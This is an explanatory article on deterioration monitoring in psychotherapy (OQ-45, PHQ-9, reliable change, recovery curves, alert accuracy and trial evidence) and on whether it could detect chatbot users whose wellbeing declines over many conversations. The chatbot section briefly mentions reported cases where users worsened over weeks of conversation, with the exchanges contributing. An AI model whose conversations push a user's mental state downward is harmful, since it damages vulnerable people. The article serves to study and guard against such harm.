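# Deterioration monitoring in psychotherapy as a model for detecting harm across chatbot conversations

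## How therapists track their patients and why the method is proposed for chatbots

In routine outcome monitoring, psychotherapy patients fill out a standard questionnaire throughout treatment, and the therapist, the patient or both see the scores. One of its main purposes is to catch deterioration while there is still time to change the treatment. Deterioration here means that a patient's score worsens by more than the questionnaire's measurement error can explain. Several countries require their mental health services to measure outcomes, and researchers have run trials of the method since 2001. It has now also been proposed as a way to detect chatbot users whose wellbeing declines over many conversations.

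### One monitored course of therapy

Barkham, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Routine Outcome Monitoring*, describe three phases in which the therapist collects scores, shares them with the patient, and acts on them. Their example is a real patient, with some details changed, whom they call Samira. She was 22. Criminal debt collectors had attacked her at home while she was pregnant, and she had miscarried. She had post-traumatic stress disorder and, since the attack, a compulsion to clean and disinfect the house. She and her therapist agreed to treat the trauma first.

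Before each session, Samira filled in a seven-question anxiety form, the GAD-7, on a screen. Monitoring software scores the answers and produces a report for the therapist within seconds. The report shows the new score alongside the patient's earlier scores and an expected recovery curve, which is the average score at each session among previous patients who started at a similar level. It also shows a second line above the curve, called the failure boundary.

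Samira's anxiety dropped a little in the first few sessions. At the fifth, her score rose well above the boundary, and the therapist received an alert that she was not on track, meaning her score was so much worse than the curve that treatment was likely to fail. The alert did not include a cause. The therapist showed her the chart and asked whether it matched how she had been feeling, then asked what was happening at home and whether anything in the therapy was not working.

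Over the next sessions, Samira and her therapist worked out that the cleaning kept her away from the memory of the attack. Talking in sessions about the cleaning, and about the quarrels it caused with her boyfriend, had the same effect because it used up the time meant for the trauma. Between sessions 8 and 12 they changed the plan. Samira cut down the cleaning and used the time to write and read an account of the attack, worked through her debts on a structured worksheet, and took up walking, drawing and photography. Her scores fell slowly, were back within the expected range by session 16, and had reached 10 out of 21 when therapy ended at session 20. That was a reliable improvement, though a score of 10 still counts as moderate anxiety by the form's usual bands. One case cannot prove that the alert led to her improvement, and most of the therapeutic work came after it.

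Some systems also help the therapist find out why a patient is not on track and choose a response. *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* (Barkham, De Jong and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient monitored with the Trier Treatment Navigator, a program that finds the most similar past patients in an archive and draws the curve from them. When the patient's score crossed the failure boundary at session 9, the program opened a clinical support tool with extra questions and suggestions for the therapist. The answers pointed to the patient's motivation and relationship with the therapist, and therapy then focused on those.

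### The questionnaires

Five questionnaires come up often in this field. Two of them, the Outcome Rating Scale and the Session Rating Scale, share a row in the table because they are used together as the Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS).

| Instrument | What it asks about | Questions and range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-45 (Outcome Questionnaire) | Distress, relationships, functioning at work or school, and wellbeing over the past week | 45 questions, 0 to 180, higher is worse | About 5 minutes |
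| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, including thoughts of death or self-harm | 9 questions, 0 to 27, higher is worse | A few minutes |
| GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder assessment) | Symptoms of anxiety over the past two weeks | 7 questions, 0 to 21, higher is worse | A few minutes |
| PCOMS: Outcome Rating Scale and Session Rating Scale | First scale: how the person is doing personally, with family, socially and overall. Second scale: how the session went | 4 lines to mark on each, 0 to 40, higher is better | About a minute each |

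The OQ-45 is the broadest of them. The psychologist Michael Lambert led its development. He reports in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015) that, in the United States, people from the general community average about 45 and patients in outpatient clinics and private practices about 81. He adds that the score reflects the disturbance a person is experiencing "or willing to report". Much of the early evidence comes from Lambert's group, and he is a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire and its software.

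Shorter forms leave out some symptoms. NHS England's *Service standards* lists what a therapist misses by relying on the GAD-7 alone, such as intrusive memories in post-traumatic stress disorder and obsessions and compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Samira had both conditions, but her form had no questions about her memories or her cleaning. Her scores showed her decline only because her general anxiety rose along with those symptoms.

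One PCOMS scale measures how the patient is doing, and the other, the Session Rating Scale, measures what the patient thought of the session. A patient can enjoy a session while getting worse. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer resembles the Session Rating Scale because it records what the user thought of the exchange, not how the user is doing.

### How many patients get worse

The usual estimate is that 5 to 10% of adults end therapy worse off than they began. Sorvisto, Charura and colleagues (2026) give that range in *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of the Literature on Routine Outcome Measures* and add that another 30 to 35% show no meaningful improvement. They cite an earlier review that Lambert co-wrote, and many other papers rely on his work for the same estimate. Other support comes from *In the Absence of Effects*, a meta-analysis of internet-based therapy, which cites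 several systematic reviews of depression and anxiety trials that found about the same range. For routine services rather than trials, *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites an average deterioration rate of 8%, from data on more than 6,000 patients.

Those people may have worsened for reasons other than therapy. *No pain, no gain revisited* points out that some patients are already in decline when they start, and others lose a job or a partner during treatment. People who get no therapy also deteriorate, and more often. Across 38 trials with depressed children and adolescents, *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* found that 6% deteriorated in the therapy groups and 13% in the control groups. A therapist can respond to a worsening score without first knowing what caused it.

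What made these figures a reason for monitoring was that therapists seldom noticed which of their patients were declining.

### Where the method came from and where it is routine

Lambert had written about deterioration since the 1970s, but by his own account the monitoring work grew out of a consulting job. A large American managed-care company wanted to measure the results of the therapy it paid for and to spend less on overseeing therapists. Tracking each patient would let its case managers concentrate on those who were not responding. Lambert's group at Brigham Young University in Utah began work on the OQ-45 in 1992, then on rules for predicting from early scores which treatments would fail, and later on software to deliver those predictions.

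The first trial of feedback, *The effects of providing therapists with feedback on patient progress during psychotherapy* (Lambert, Whipple and colleagues, 2001), divided 609 patients into two groups whose therapists received progress reports and two whose therapists did not. Among patients whom the method had predicted would fail, those whose therapists received reports had better outcomes. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) counts more than sixty studies since then.

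The American Psychological Association recommends routine monitoring, and the Joint Commission, an American health care quality body, requires organisations to assess outcomes with a standardised tool. National authorities in Australia, Canada, England and Norway also require outcome measurement. Similar efforts in the Netherlands and Israel ran into difficulties.

England runs the practice nationally. Its programme of talking therapies for anxiety and depression started in 2008, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *The IAPT manual*, and has been called NHS Talking Therapies since 2023. Every patient fills in the PHQ-9 at every session, and by default the GAD-7 as well. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) record 674,683 referrals that completed a course of treatment in that year, averaging 8.6 sessions. Patients often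 stop coming without warning, but because they fill in a form at every session, there is always a last score to use. The service therefore has outcome data on over 98% of the people it treats. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, also expects services to record the response to anxiety treatment at every session, in its *Quality statement 4*.

A clinic can hand out questionnaires for years without using an expected recovery curve or a warning signal, which de Jong and colleagues describe as features of more advanced systems. Many therapists are also unenthusiastic about the questionnaires. Sorvisto and colleagues report complaints about paperwork, patients who tire of the same questions, and measures that interfere with the therapeutic relationship. Early schemes served funders more than patients, and therapists often took part only as a formality.

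### Terms for the accuracy of alerts

Sensitivity is the share of people the system flags among those who get worse, and specificity is the share not flagged among those who do not get worse. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

In a study of 550 clients at a university counselling centre, 40 had deteriorated by the end of therapy. Lambert reports that the statistical method had flagged 36 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, but other accounts of the study differ. *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (Lambert, 2016) gives 85%, and the abstract of the study itself, *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005), gives 100%. Lambert estimates that 20 to 40% of patients go off track. If the method flagged 20% of the clients in this study, or 110, then 74 of the alerts were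 false. The positive predictive value would be 33% (36 out of 110) and the specificity about 85% (436 out of 510). If it flagged 40%, or 220, the positive predictive value would fall to 16%.

So a system can find nearly everyone who is getting worse even though most of its alerts are false. Clinics can tolerate this because a false alert takes up a few minutes of a conversation the therapist would have had anyway.

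### Why the method is suggested for chatbots

Many people now talk to chatbots about their worries, relationships and low moods. Some use mental health apps designed for emotional or psychological support, while others use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were not built as treatments. In a number of reported cases of serious harm, the user's condition worsened over weeks or months of conversation. Harmful drift is a gradual worsening of a user's state over many exchanges, to which the exchanges contribute. A safety check that examines one message at a time is poorly suited to catching it, because each message may look ordinary by itself.

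Therapists face a similar difficulty with slow decline, and routine outcome monitoring is their most developed way of addressing it. The method is appealing partly because it tracks the person rather than the conversation. Barkham and colleagues describe it as independent of any theory of therapy, so a psychoanalyst and a behaviour therapist can use the same questionnaire and the same alert without changing how they work. A chatbot company could likewise look for users who are getting worse without first agreeing on what counts as a harmful reply. The method is also quick, since patients can complete the OQ-45 in five minutes and the software produces the report in about a second.

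The case for using this method with chatbots relies on an analogy with therapy, but a chatbot user usually has no clinician, intake assessment or appointments. For the method to carry over, six conditions that hold more or less well in a clinic would also have to hold for chatbots or have a workable substitute.

1. It is possible to measure the person's state repeatedly. Patients answer the same questions before each session and, ideally, know why. Even so, the score depends on what they choose to disclose. Låver, McAleavey and colleagues (2026), in *Deterioration in mental health*, interviewed 15 Norwegian outpatients and heard accounts of hiding symptoms from other people, sometimes without meaning to.

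2. It is possible to tell real change from noise. Anyone's score moves a few points between one week and the next. The makers of clinical questionnaires have worked out how large a difference has to be before it means something.

3. There is an expected course to compare the person with. Clinics hold archives of past patients who began at a similar level and then had treatment. People who open a chatbot to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet are not on a course of recovery, and it is unclear what theirs should look like.

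4. Contact is regular enough. Therapy has appointments, so scores arrive at known intervals and a missing one stands out.

5. The alert reaches someone able to act on it. In therapy that is a professional who knows the patient, is often about to see them, and can take the problem to a supervisor.

6. Acting on the alert helps. Trials in therapy find a modest benefit on average, and it comes about because the therapist changes the treatment. A chatbot company would need something to change as well, and grounds for thinking that the change leaves the user better off.

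## How a score is judged to show real worsening

A patient who scores 12 on a depression questionnaire one week and 15 the next may be getting worse, or may just have answered two or three questions differently. Clinical systems use two tests to tell these cases apart. Reliable change compares the new score with the patient's score at intake, and the expected recovery curve compares it with the scores of earlier patients who started at a similar level.

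### Reliable change

Trials of therapy used to report average differences between groups, which reveal little about how many individual patients got better or worse. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out a rule for the single patient. It rests on how far apart two scores could plausibly be if the patient had not changed at all. A change counts as reliable when it is larger than this threshold:

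threshold = 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

Reliability is how consistently the questionnaire measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no measurement error. SD is the standard deviation, or how widely scores spread across a group of people. Multiplying SD by √(1 − reliability) gives the typical size of the error in one score. The formula includes the 2 because a change involves two scores, each with its own error. The original 1984 version left out the 2. A 1986 correction added it, and *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, an online guide to the method, calls that correction crucial. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. If two scores differ only because of error, the difference will stay inside the threshold 95% of the time.

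Jacobson and Truax tried the rule on 30 couples in marital therapy. On their measure of marital satisfaction, where higher is better, a score had to move about 10 points to count as a real change. One couple's score fell from 61 to 52, which counted as unchanged, and another's fell from 80 to 60.5, which counted as deteriorated.

Suppose, for illustration, that patients' PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and that the form's reliability is 0.87. One minus 0.87 is 0.13, twice that is 0.26, and the square root is about 0.51. Multiplying by 6 and then by 1.96 gives a threshold of 6.0 points, which matches the 6 points NHS Talking Therapies uses. The threshold would be 7.4 with a reliability of 0.80 and 5.3 with a reliability of 0.90.

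Under that rule, a rise from 2 to 8 counts even though both scores are below the usual cut-off for depression, but a rise from 9 to 14, which takes a patient from the form's mild band to the top of its moderate band, does not. *Incentives in Healthcare Systems*, which applies reliable change to NHS therapy data, treats this independence from cut-offs as an advantage, because the rule can recognise progress in patients who still score as unwell. The rule cannot detect deterioration in patients who start at 22 or higher, because the PHQ-9 stops at 27.

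A total score can also hide a change in the answer that matters most. If a patient's answer to the question about death or self-harm goes from "not at all" to "nearly every day", the total rises by only 3 points, which is half the threshold. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018) therefore tells therapists and supervisors to check individual answers as well as totals. It also warns against relying on such questions alone. Four out of five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated "low risk" at their last contact.

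The manual bases a service's official deterioration rate on a pair of measures. For a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder, the pair is the PHQ-9 and a checklist of trauma symptoms. The GAD-7 replaces the checklist only when the checklist is missing. This pair would have covered the memories that Samira's form left out.

### Why the OQ-45 threshold could be 14 points or 28

Lambert gives 14 points as the reliable change threshold for the OQ-45. He also reports two reliabilities and a separate standard deviation for each group tested. Putting these values into the reliable change formula gives four different thresholds.

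| Group | Reliability 0.93 (agreement among the questions at one sitting) | Reliability 0.84 (agreement between two sittings three weeks apart) |
|---|---|---|
| General community, SD 18.57 | 13.6 points | 20.6 points |
| Outpatients, SD 24.82 | 18.2 points | 27.5 points |

Only the first of these matches the 14 points in use. The choice of reliability determines what counts as noise. People's moods and circumstances really change over three weeks, so using 0.84 counts ordinary ups and downs as error, along with any flaws in the form. Using 0.93 does not, so a 14-point rise may be a real change that is no larger than the swings many people go through. Jacobson and Truax used the reliability between two sittings in their worked example, which gives a stricter test.

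There is some evidence that a 14-point change corresponds to a difference people notice. Lambert describes a study in which patients classed as improved on the OQ-45, and their therapists, also gave the highest ratings of change. This finding supports the threshold for improvement more than for deterioration.

The formula also assumes a single comparison, such as intake against the last session. If a patient's true state never changes, one later score has a 2.5% chance of looking reliably worse. In monitoring, however, the comparison is repeated at every session. Over ten sessions after intake, the chance of at least one false reading rises to about 14%, if the errors are normally distributed and independent. Much of the increase comes from the intake score, because a patient who happened to score too low on the first day will look worse at every later session.

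### The expected recovery curve

Reliable change cannot detect a treatment that is doing nothing. A patient who starts at 80 on the OQ-45 and is still at 80 after fifteen sessions has not deteriorated, but most patients would have improved by then. Comparing the patient's scores with the expected recovery curve shows this kind of failure.

To build a curve of expected recovery, a service needs past patients' scores from intake and each later session. Its statisticians group the patients by intake score, since people who start out very distressed have more room to improve than people who start near the normal range. They then average each group's scores at each later session and usually fit a smooth line through the averages. The line tends to drop quickly and then flatten. Lambert reports that patients whose improvement lasts often improve within the first five sessions. Half of patients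 have improved reliably after 8 sessions, but it takes about 18 for half to return to the normal range.

Earlier patients' scores were scattered around that line, and the amount of scatter determines where the failure boundary goes:

boundary = expected score at that session + k × SD of earlier patients' scores around the curve

The designers choose k. If the scores are normally distributed, a k of 1.28 leaves about 10% of earlier patients' scores above the boundary at any one session, and a k of 1 leaves about 16%. A lower k catches more of the patients who are in trouble but also produces more false alerts. The share of patients flagged over the whole treatment is higher than these figures, because each patient can cross the boundary at any session.

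The smooth curve is also a little misleading about how people recover. According to Lambert, lasting change more often comes as one sudden, large improvement than as a series of small ones. If so, the curve averages sudden improvements that happened at different times, and few individual patients followed it. A patient who improves late may trigger an alert shortly before getting better. The later part of the curve has another weakness because it includes only patients who were still in therapy by then, which leaves out those who recovered quickly and those who gave up.

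Lambert finds that patients rarely become reliably worse before they improve, so a worsening score in the first few sessions is seldom just a stage of recovery.

### Rational and empirical rules

A boundary taken from an archive is an empirical rule. The alternative is a rational rule, in which experienced clinicians agree beforehand how much worsening, or how little progress, should cause concern at each stage of therapy. They might decide that any patient who starts in the clinical range and is 10 points worse by the third session needs attention.

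A service can start using a rational rule on its first day, and a therapist can easily see why it produced an alert, but nobody knows in advance how many patients it will flag or miss. An empirical rule needs a large archive, ideally covering thousands of patients, but its designers can set the share of patients it flags and test it on cases they left out of the calculation. Lambert cites five studies in which statistical methods identified between 85% and 100% of negative outcomes before treatment ended.

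An empirical rule also reflects the standard of care in its archive. If earlier patients had mediocre therapy, a new patient counts as on track by doing about as well as they did.

### One invented patient

Suppose a patient scores 80 on the OQ-45 at her first session. Earlier patients who began near 80 averaged 76 at the second session, 73 at the third, 71 at the fourth and 69 at the fifth. The service has set its boundary 17 points above these averages. Her score would have to reach 94 to count as reliable deterioration.

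At the second session she scores 82. Most people would have improved slightly by then, but her score is below the boundary of 93, so her therapist receives no alert. At the third session she scores 85, and the boundary has dropped to 90. At the fourth she scores 89, one point above the boundary of 88, and her therapist receives an alert. She is only 9 points worse than when she started, which is well within the measurement error that reliable change allows for, but she is 18 points worse than the average patient like her. At the fifth session she scores 90 and still has not reliably deteriorated.

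The alert came early because her score was rising while the expected score was falling. If her score had stayed at 80, the boundary would eventually have dropped below it, and she would have been classed as "not on track" without getting any worse.

### What therapists notice without the scores

An alert is useful only if the therapist does not already know that the client is getting worse. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, a 2005 study of 550 counselling-centre clients, tested whether therapists know this by comparing their judgements with a statistical method. According to Lambert, one of its authors, the study involved 20 trainees and 20 professionals with an average of ten years' experience after their doctorates. For three weeks, they recorded at the end of every session whether they expected the client to finish therapy worse off and whether the client was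 worse that day than at the start of therapy. They knew that the OQ-45 would be used to measure the outcome, how large a change in score would count, and that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate, but they could not see the scores.

The therapists predicted that 3 of 550 clients would deteriorate. Only one of those three was among the 40 who had deteriorated by the end of therapy, and that prediction came from a trainee rather than an experienced professional.

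Reported figures for the statistical method's sensitivity probably differ partly because they refer to different points in therapy. The study's abstract gives 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of therapy, so the 85% in Lambert's 2016 account appears to be the third-session figure.

The 85% at the third session is more meaningful than the 100% at the end of therapy, because there was still time to act. The 100% is close to automatic, because the outcome depended on the difference between the first and last OQ-45 scores, and the algorithm had both by then.

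The comparison also put the therapists at a disadvantage. When 8% of clients deteriorate, someone who always predicts that the client will be fine is right 92% of the time. A therapist trying to be accurate should predict deterioration only for clients who are more likely than not to get worse, and there may have been very few of them. The algorithm could flag even clients who would probably be fine.

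That excuse does not apply to the therapists' answers about how clients were doing on the day. According to Lambert, they saw nearly 40% of clients as improved even though those clients were reporting more symptoms than when they started. He suggests this is because therapists need to be optimistic to do the work, clients sometimes hide bad reactions during a session, and no one can go through every area of a client's life each week without a questionnaire. Therapists also tend to think well of their own results. In a survey he cites, 90% placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession.

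*Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined case notes from five years of records at a large university counselling centre in the American Midwest. Clients filled in the OQ-45 before each session, but therapists received no alerts. Of 4,253 clients with at least two scores, 386 had started in the clinical range and later scored at least 14 points worse. The researchers took a random sample of these clients, kept the 70 cases in which the same therapist had seen the client at intake and at the session with the worse score, and read the note for that session.

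Only 15 of the 70 notes recorded that the client was worse. Another 6 included the OQ-45 score without comment, 6 recorded no change, and 2 described an improvement. The remaining 41 did not mention the client's progress.

It is hard to compare a client's fifth session with the first from memory after dozens of sessions with other people. Some of the 14-point rises may also have been noise, in which case the therapist had little to notice. Hatfield and colleagues therefore looked for the clearest cases, in which a client's score had risen by 30 points or more from one session to the next, which is more than the strictest of the four OQ-45 thresholds above. Therapists recorded a decline in 13 of 41 such notes, or 32%.

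A therapist may have noticed the change without recording it, since notes are short and some therapists write down little beyond the topics of the session. The study also took place at only one centre, and the lead researcher alone sorted the notes into categories. But the 30-point result is hard to explain by poor note-taking alone, because a jump of that size would normally be the main clinical fact of the session.

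The team also asked psychologists across the United States how they knew when a client was getting worse. Of the 36 who gave usable answers, 32 named worsening symptoms in some form, which the case notes often left out. Only 4 mentioned a rating scale.

### How many alerts are false

The estimate that 16 to 33% of alerts were correct among the 550 counselling-centre clients depends on how many clients the method flagged. The flagged share varies between clinics, from about 18% to more than 40% according to Lambert. In the trials he listed in 2015, it ranged from 11% (66 of 609 patients) in the first trial to 56% (207 of 370) in a later one at outpatient clinics.

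The positive predictive value follows from three numbers:

positive predictive value = share who deteriorate × sensitivity ÷ share flagged

If 8% of patients deteriorate and the method detects 85% of them, then 38% of flagged patients will deteriorate in a clinic that flags 18% of its patients, and 17% will in a clinic that flags 40%. Detecting every deteriorating patient would raise these figures only to 44% and 20% if the clinics still flagged the same share of patients, because they flag far more patients than get worse.

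This calculation assumes that the deterioration rate is 8% everywhere, which is unlikely. Lambert notes that patients deteriorate more often in clinics with more disturbed patients, and those clinics probably flag more people. If 15% of patients deteriorated in the clinic that flags 40%, its positive predictive value would be about 32%. The 85% sensitivity used in the calculation also comes from only one counselling centre. The calculation also ignores any effect of the alerts. If a therapist responds to an alert and the patient recovers, a correct warning will look like a false one.

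A more direct estimate avoids that last problem. Lambert's group pooled six of its own trials and looked at patients whom the software had flagged but whose therapists never received the alerts. Of these patients, 20.1% deteriorated, so about one alert in five would have been correct. Five of the six trials took place at the same university counselling centre, so the figure may differ elsewhere.

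The same data show that many of the other alerts were not really mistakes. Among flagged patients whose therapists received no alert, only 22.3% had a positive outcome, and nearly 58% neither deteriorated nor clearly improved. An alert was therefore wrong four times out of five as a prediction that a patient would end up worse, but right almost four times out of five as a sign that the treatment was not helping.

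A therapist has reason to talk to a patient whose score shows either worsening or a failure to improve. Outside treatment, only worsening counts, because a person who is not trying to recover from anything is not expected to improve.

### What the tests take for granted

Judging whether a change is reliable requires a trustworthy starting score to compare later scores with. In a clinic, this is the intake score, which the patient gives on a known date before treatment begins. Chatbot users usually have no such score.

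The recovery curve depends on the intake score too, because services use it to choose earlier patients for comparison. Those patients must also be comparable in ways the score does not capture. Two people can both score 80 on the OQ-45, one after a divorce and the other after ten years of depression, and there is little reason to expect them to follow the same course. Clinics can work with a rough match because everyone in the archive sought help for a psychological problem and then received therapy for it.

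The curve slopes because of that therapy and the recovery patients make over the same weeks. Without a treatment meant to produce recovery, the most natural expectation is that a person's score will stay about the same. The curve is then flat, and the boundary above it works much like a reliable change threshold. For the invented patient, a flat curve at 80 with the same 17-point margin would put the boundary at 97, so her score of 90 at the fifth session would not have set off an alert.

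## What alerts to therapists achieve

Studies find that patients' symptoms improve slightly more, on average, when their therapists receive progress feedback than when they do not. It is less clear whether feedback prevents deterioration, and its effects seem to depend a lot on what the therapist receives along with the score.

### The average effect

The broadest evidence comes from *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 58 studies, most of them randomised trials, with 21,699 patients in total. Patients whose therapists received feedback improved more than those whose therapists did not, with an effect size of d = 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). Here d is the difference between the two groups' average improvement, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores before treatment.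 For outpatients on the OQ-45, a d of 0.15 is a little under 4 points, well short of the 14-point threshold for reliable change in a single patient.

With a d of 0.15, if one patient is picked at random from each group, the one from the feedback group will have improved more about 54% of the time. Barkham and colleagues describe this as an advantage of about 8%, the gap between 54% and 46%. They point out that this adds to what the therapy already achieves, at low cost.

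About 72% of the variation in results came from real differences between studies rather than chance, so some clinics probably gain much more than others. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, because only four studies measured symptoms a month or more after treatment, and their combined result was not statistically significant.

In the 39 studies that reported dropout figures, 20.9% of patients dropped out when their therapists received feedback, compared with 24.5% without feedback. The odds of dropping out, meaning the share of patients who dropped out divided by the share who did not, were 0.32 without feedback and 0.26 with it. That is a ratio of about 1.2, where 1 would mean no difference. The published odds ratio is slightly different, at 1.19 (interval 1.03 to 1.38), because the researchers calculated a ratio for each study before combining them. They also counted people who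 left the study but stayed in therapy as dropouts, so the effect on dropout from therapy may be smaller.

The result for deterioration is weaker. Across 26 studies, 5.4% of patients deteriorated without feedback and 4.6% with it, a difference of one patient in 125. The odds ratio was 1.16, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.35 that includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant. Even if the true ratio were 1.35, feedback would lower the deterioration rate only from 5.4% to about 4.1%.

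### Patients who are not on track

For patients who were not on track, de Jong and colleagues found a d of 0.17, hardly more than for the whole group. That figure comes from the 27 studies that reported on these patients separately. The separate figure is needed because most patients never triggered an alert, so an average over everyone could hide a large benefit for the few who did.

Lambert's group found larger effects in its own trials. *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure* (Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart, 2010) reanalysed the six trials used to estimate that about one alert in five is correct. The table compares the flagged patients in those trials by what their therapists received. The last column includes only patients who stayed in therapy long enough that the feedback could have helped.

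| Who received what | Flagged patients | Deteriorated | Improved | Deteriorated, among those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 318 | 20.1% | 22.3% | Not calculated |
| Scores to the therapist | 427 | 13.6% | 30.9% | 9.1% |
| Scores to the therapist and the patient | 222 | 15.8% | 38.7% | 14.7% |
| Scores and clinical support tools | 415 | 11.3% | 37.6% | 5.5% |

Among all flagged patients, deterioration was about a third lower when therapists received scores than when they received no feedback, and 44% lower when they also received support tools. Among patients who stayed in therapy, it was 55% and 73% lower, but that comparison was uneven. To count as having stayed, a patient in the scores-only group usually had to attend at least five sessions and give a score at least two sessions after the alert. The researchers applied no such filter to the 318 patients without feedback,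 so that group still included people who left therapy soon after a bad score, which then counted as their outcome.

The figures for all flagged patients are sounder but still have weaknesses. By the time of the last two trials, the university counselling centre had made feedback part of its standard care, so those trials had no group without it. Shimokawa and colleagues therefore had to compare many of the support-tool patients with patients from earlier trials. In the one trial that had both support tools and a group without feedback, therapists chose which patients received the tools. Patients with support tools also attended 3.4 more sessions on average than flagged patients without feedback, so some of their advantage may come from more therapy.

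When patients received the scores as well as therapists, more patients improved, but their deterioration rate was not significantly lower than without feedback. Shimokawa and colleagues suspect that seeing the scores helps some patients and hinders others.

The contrast with the 2021 analysis comes partly from who is counted. Across all 6,151 patients in Lambert's six trials, flagged or not, 6.1% deteriorated without feedback and 4.7% with some form of it, close to the 5.4% and 4.6% in the 2021 analysis. The difference between Lambert's two rates somewhat understates the effect of feedback, because a larger share of the patients with feedback were flagged.

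### Why the reviews disagree

Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence, published a more sceptical assessment. *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment* (Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues, 2016) pooled 12 randomised trials with 3,696 patients. Outcomes were 0.07 standard deviations better with feedback, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. The reviewers found insufficient evidence to support routine monitoring for common mental health disorders.

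The two reviews' results for flagged patients are closer than their conclusions suggest. In an unplanned analysis of 923 patients who were not on track, Kendrick and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit of 0.22, slightly larger than the 0.17 in the 2021 analysis. Kim de Jong, who led the 2021 analysis, was also one of the Cochrane reviewers.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of studies. The Cochrane review included only randomised trials in adults, and its main calculation used only trials with the OQ-45 or the Outcome Rating Scale. Shimokawa and colleagues included only their own group's trials, nearly all from one counselling centre. The 2021 analysis by de Jong and colleagues included studies from many countries, with various questionnaires, and some were not randomised. When they limited their calculation to the studies in a 2018 review by Lambert's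 group, the effect for flagged patients rose from 0.17 to 0.36. This is close to the 0.33 reported in the 2018 review, so different statistical methods do not explain the gap between the two analyses.

The monitoring systems also serve different purposes. Studies of the OQ-45 system, which was designed to warn therapists about failing treatments, found an effect of 0.13 across all patients and 0.25 among those not on track. For PCOMS, the effect was 0.24 across all patients and 0.08 among those not on track. PCOMS was designed to start a conversation at every session, which may help patients in general but do little for those not on track.

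Who ran a study may also have influenced its result. Studies that involved a developer of the feedback system found an average effect of 0.21, compared with 0.12 in the others. That difference could be due to chance, and Kendrick and colleagues found no significant difference between trials that involved Lambert and trials that didn't. Studies in the United States found about twice the effect of studies elsewhere (0.23 against 0.11). De Jong and colleagues suspect that differences in care systems explain much of this gap.

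A more serious problem is that many studies used the same questionnaire to give feedback and to measure the outcome. A patient who discusses their score with the therapist every week learns which answers indicate progress, and may answer more favourably to please the therapist. The effect was 0.19 in studies that did this and 0.08 in studies that measured the outcome with a separate questionnaire, with a confidence interval for the latter that extended to zero.

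The problem is clearest with the Outcome Rating Scale, which patients often fill in with the therapist present. In PCOMS studies that used both this scale and another questionnaire, the effect size was 0.35 on the scale and 0.15 on the other questionnaire. The scale may be more sensitive to change, or it may exaggerate the benefit. In the Cochrane review, 13 of the 17 trials measured outcomes with the same questionnaire they used for feedback, and the reviewers judged all 17 to be at high risk of bias.

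Effects have also shrunk by about 0.02 per year since the first trial in 2001. One reason may be that patients in the comparison groups now often receive some monitoring. But excluding five studies with such monitoring raised the overall effect only from 0.15 to 0.17.

### What the therapist receives with the alert

For chatbots, the most important result in the 2021 analysis is a comparison of three kinds of feedback. Some therapists received only the patient's scores, others could also compare the scores with an expected recovery curve, and a third group received clinical support tools as well. The effects below are for patients who were not on track.

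| What the therapist received | Studies | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 5 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.25 |
| Scores and expected recovery curve | 16 | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Scores, curve and clinical support tools | 6 | 0.36 | 0.22 to 0.50 |

These effects are roughly 1, 3 and 9 points on the OQ-45. A company that calculated a wellbeing score for each user and did no more than display it would be offering something close to the intervention in the first row.

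De Jong and colleagues explain this with feedback intervention theory, Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 account of the effects of feedback in general. According to the theory, people compare feedback with a goal or standard, and noticing a gap motivates them to change their behaviour. A therapist who sees only that a patient scored 80 has to remember what score to expect. The recovery curve shows that similar patients were at 69 by this session, which makes the gap easy to notice. The theory also predicts that specific feedback works better than general feedback, and support tools are specific because they suggest where the problem lies.

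Some of the theory's other predictions had less support. The theory predicts that feedback helps most when a patient is doing badly, but the effect for patients not on track was almost the same as for all patients. It also predicts that prompt feedback works better than delayed feedback, but among patients not on track, outcomes were no different whether the therapist received the report by the session or up to a week later.

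A widely used support tool, the Assessment for Signal Clients, is a second questionnaire that the patient fills in after an alert. It covers four possible obstacles:

- the relationship with the therapist
- motivation for therapy
- support from other people
- difficult events in the patient's life

Barkham and colleagues cite studies that linked deterioration more closely to poor social support, suicidal thoughts, low motivation and life events than to the relationship with the therapist. If that is right, a therapist who looks for the cause only in the sessions will often miss it.

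Therapists can also do this work without a special questionnaire. In what Barkham and colleagues call clinical troubleshooting, the therapist forms a hypothesis about what is blocking progress, changes the treatment accordingly and checks later scores to see if it helped. The therapist may change the pace or goals of therapy, the exercises between sessions or the type of treatment.

The evidence for support tools is weaker than the gap between 0.12 and 0.36 suggests. The figures come from different sets of studies, and nearly all the studies with support tools used the OQ-45 system, so the tools' effect is hard to separate from the system's. De Jong and colleagues also tested many such differences without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely.

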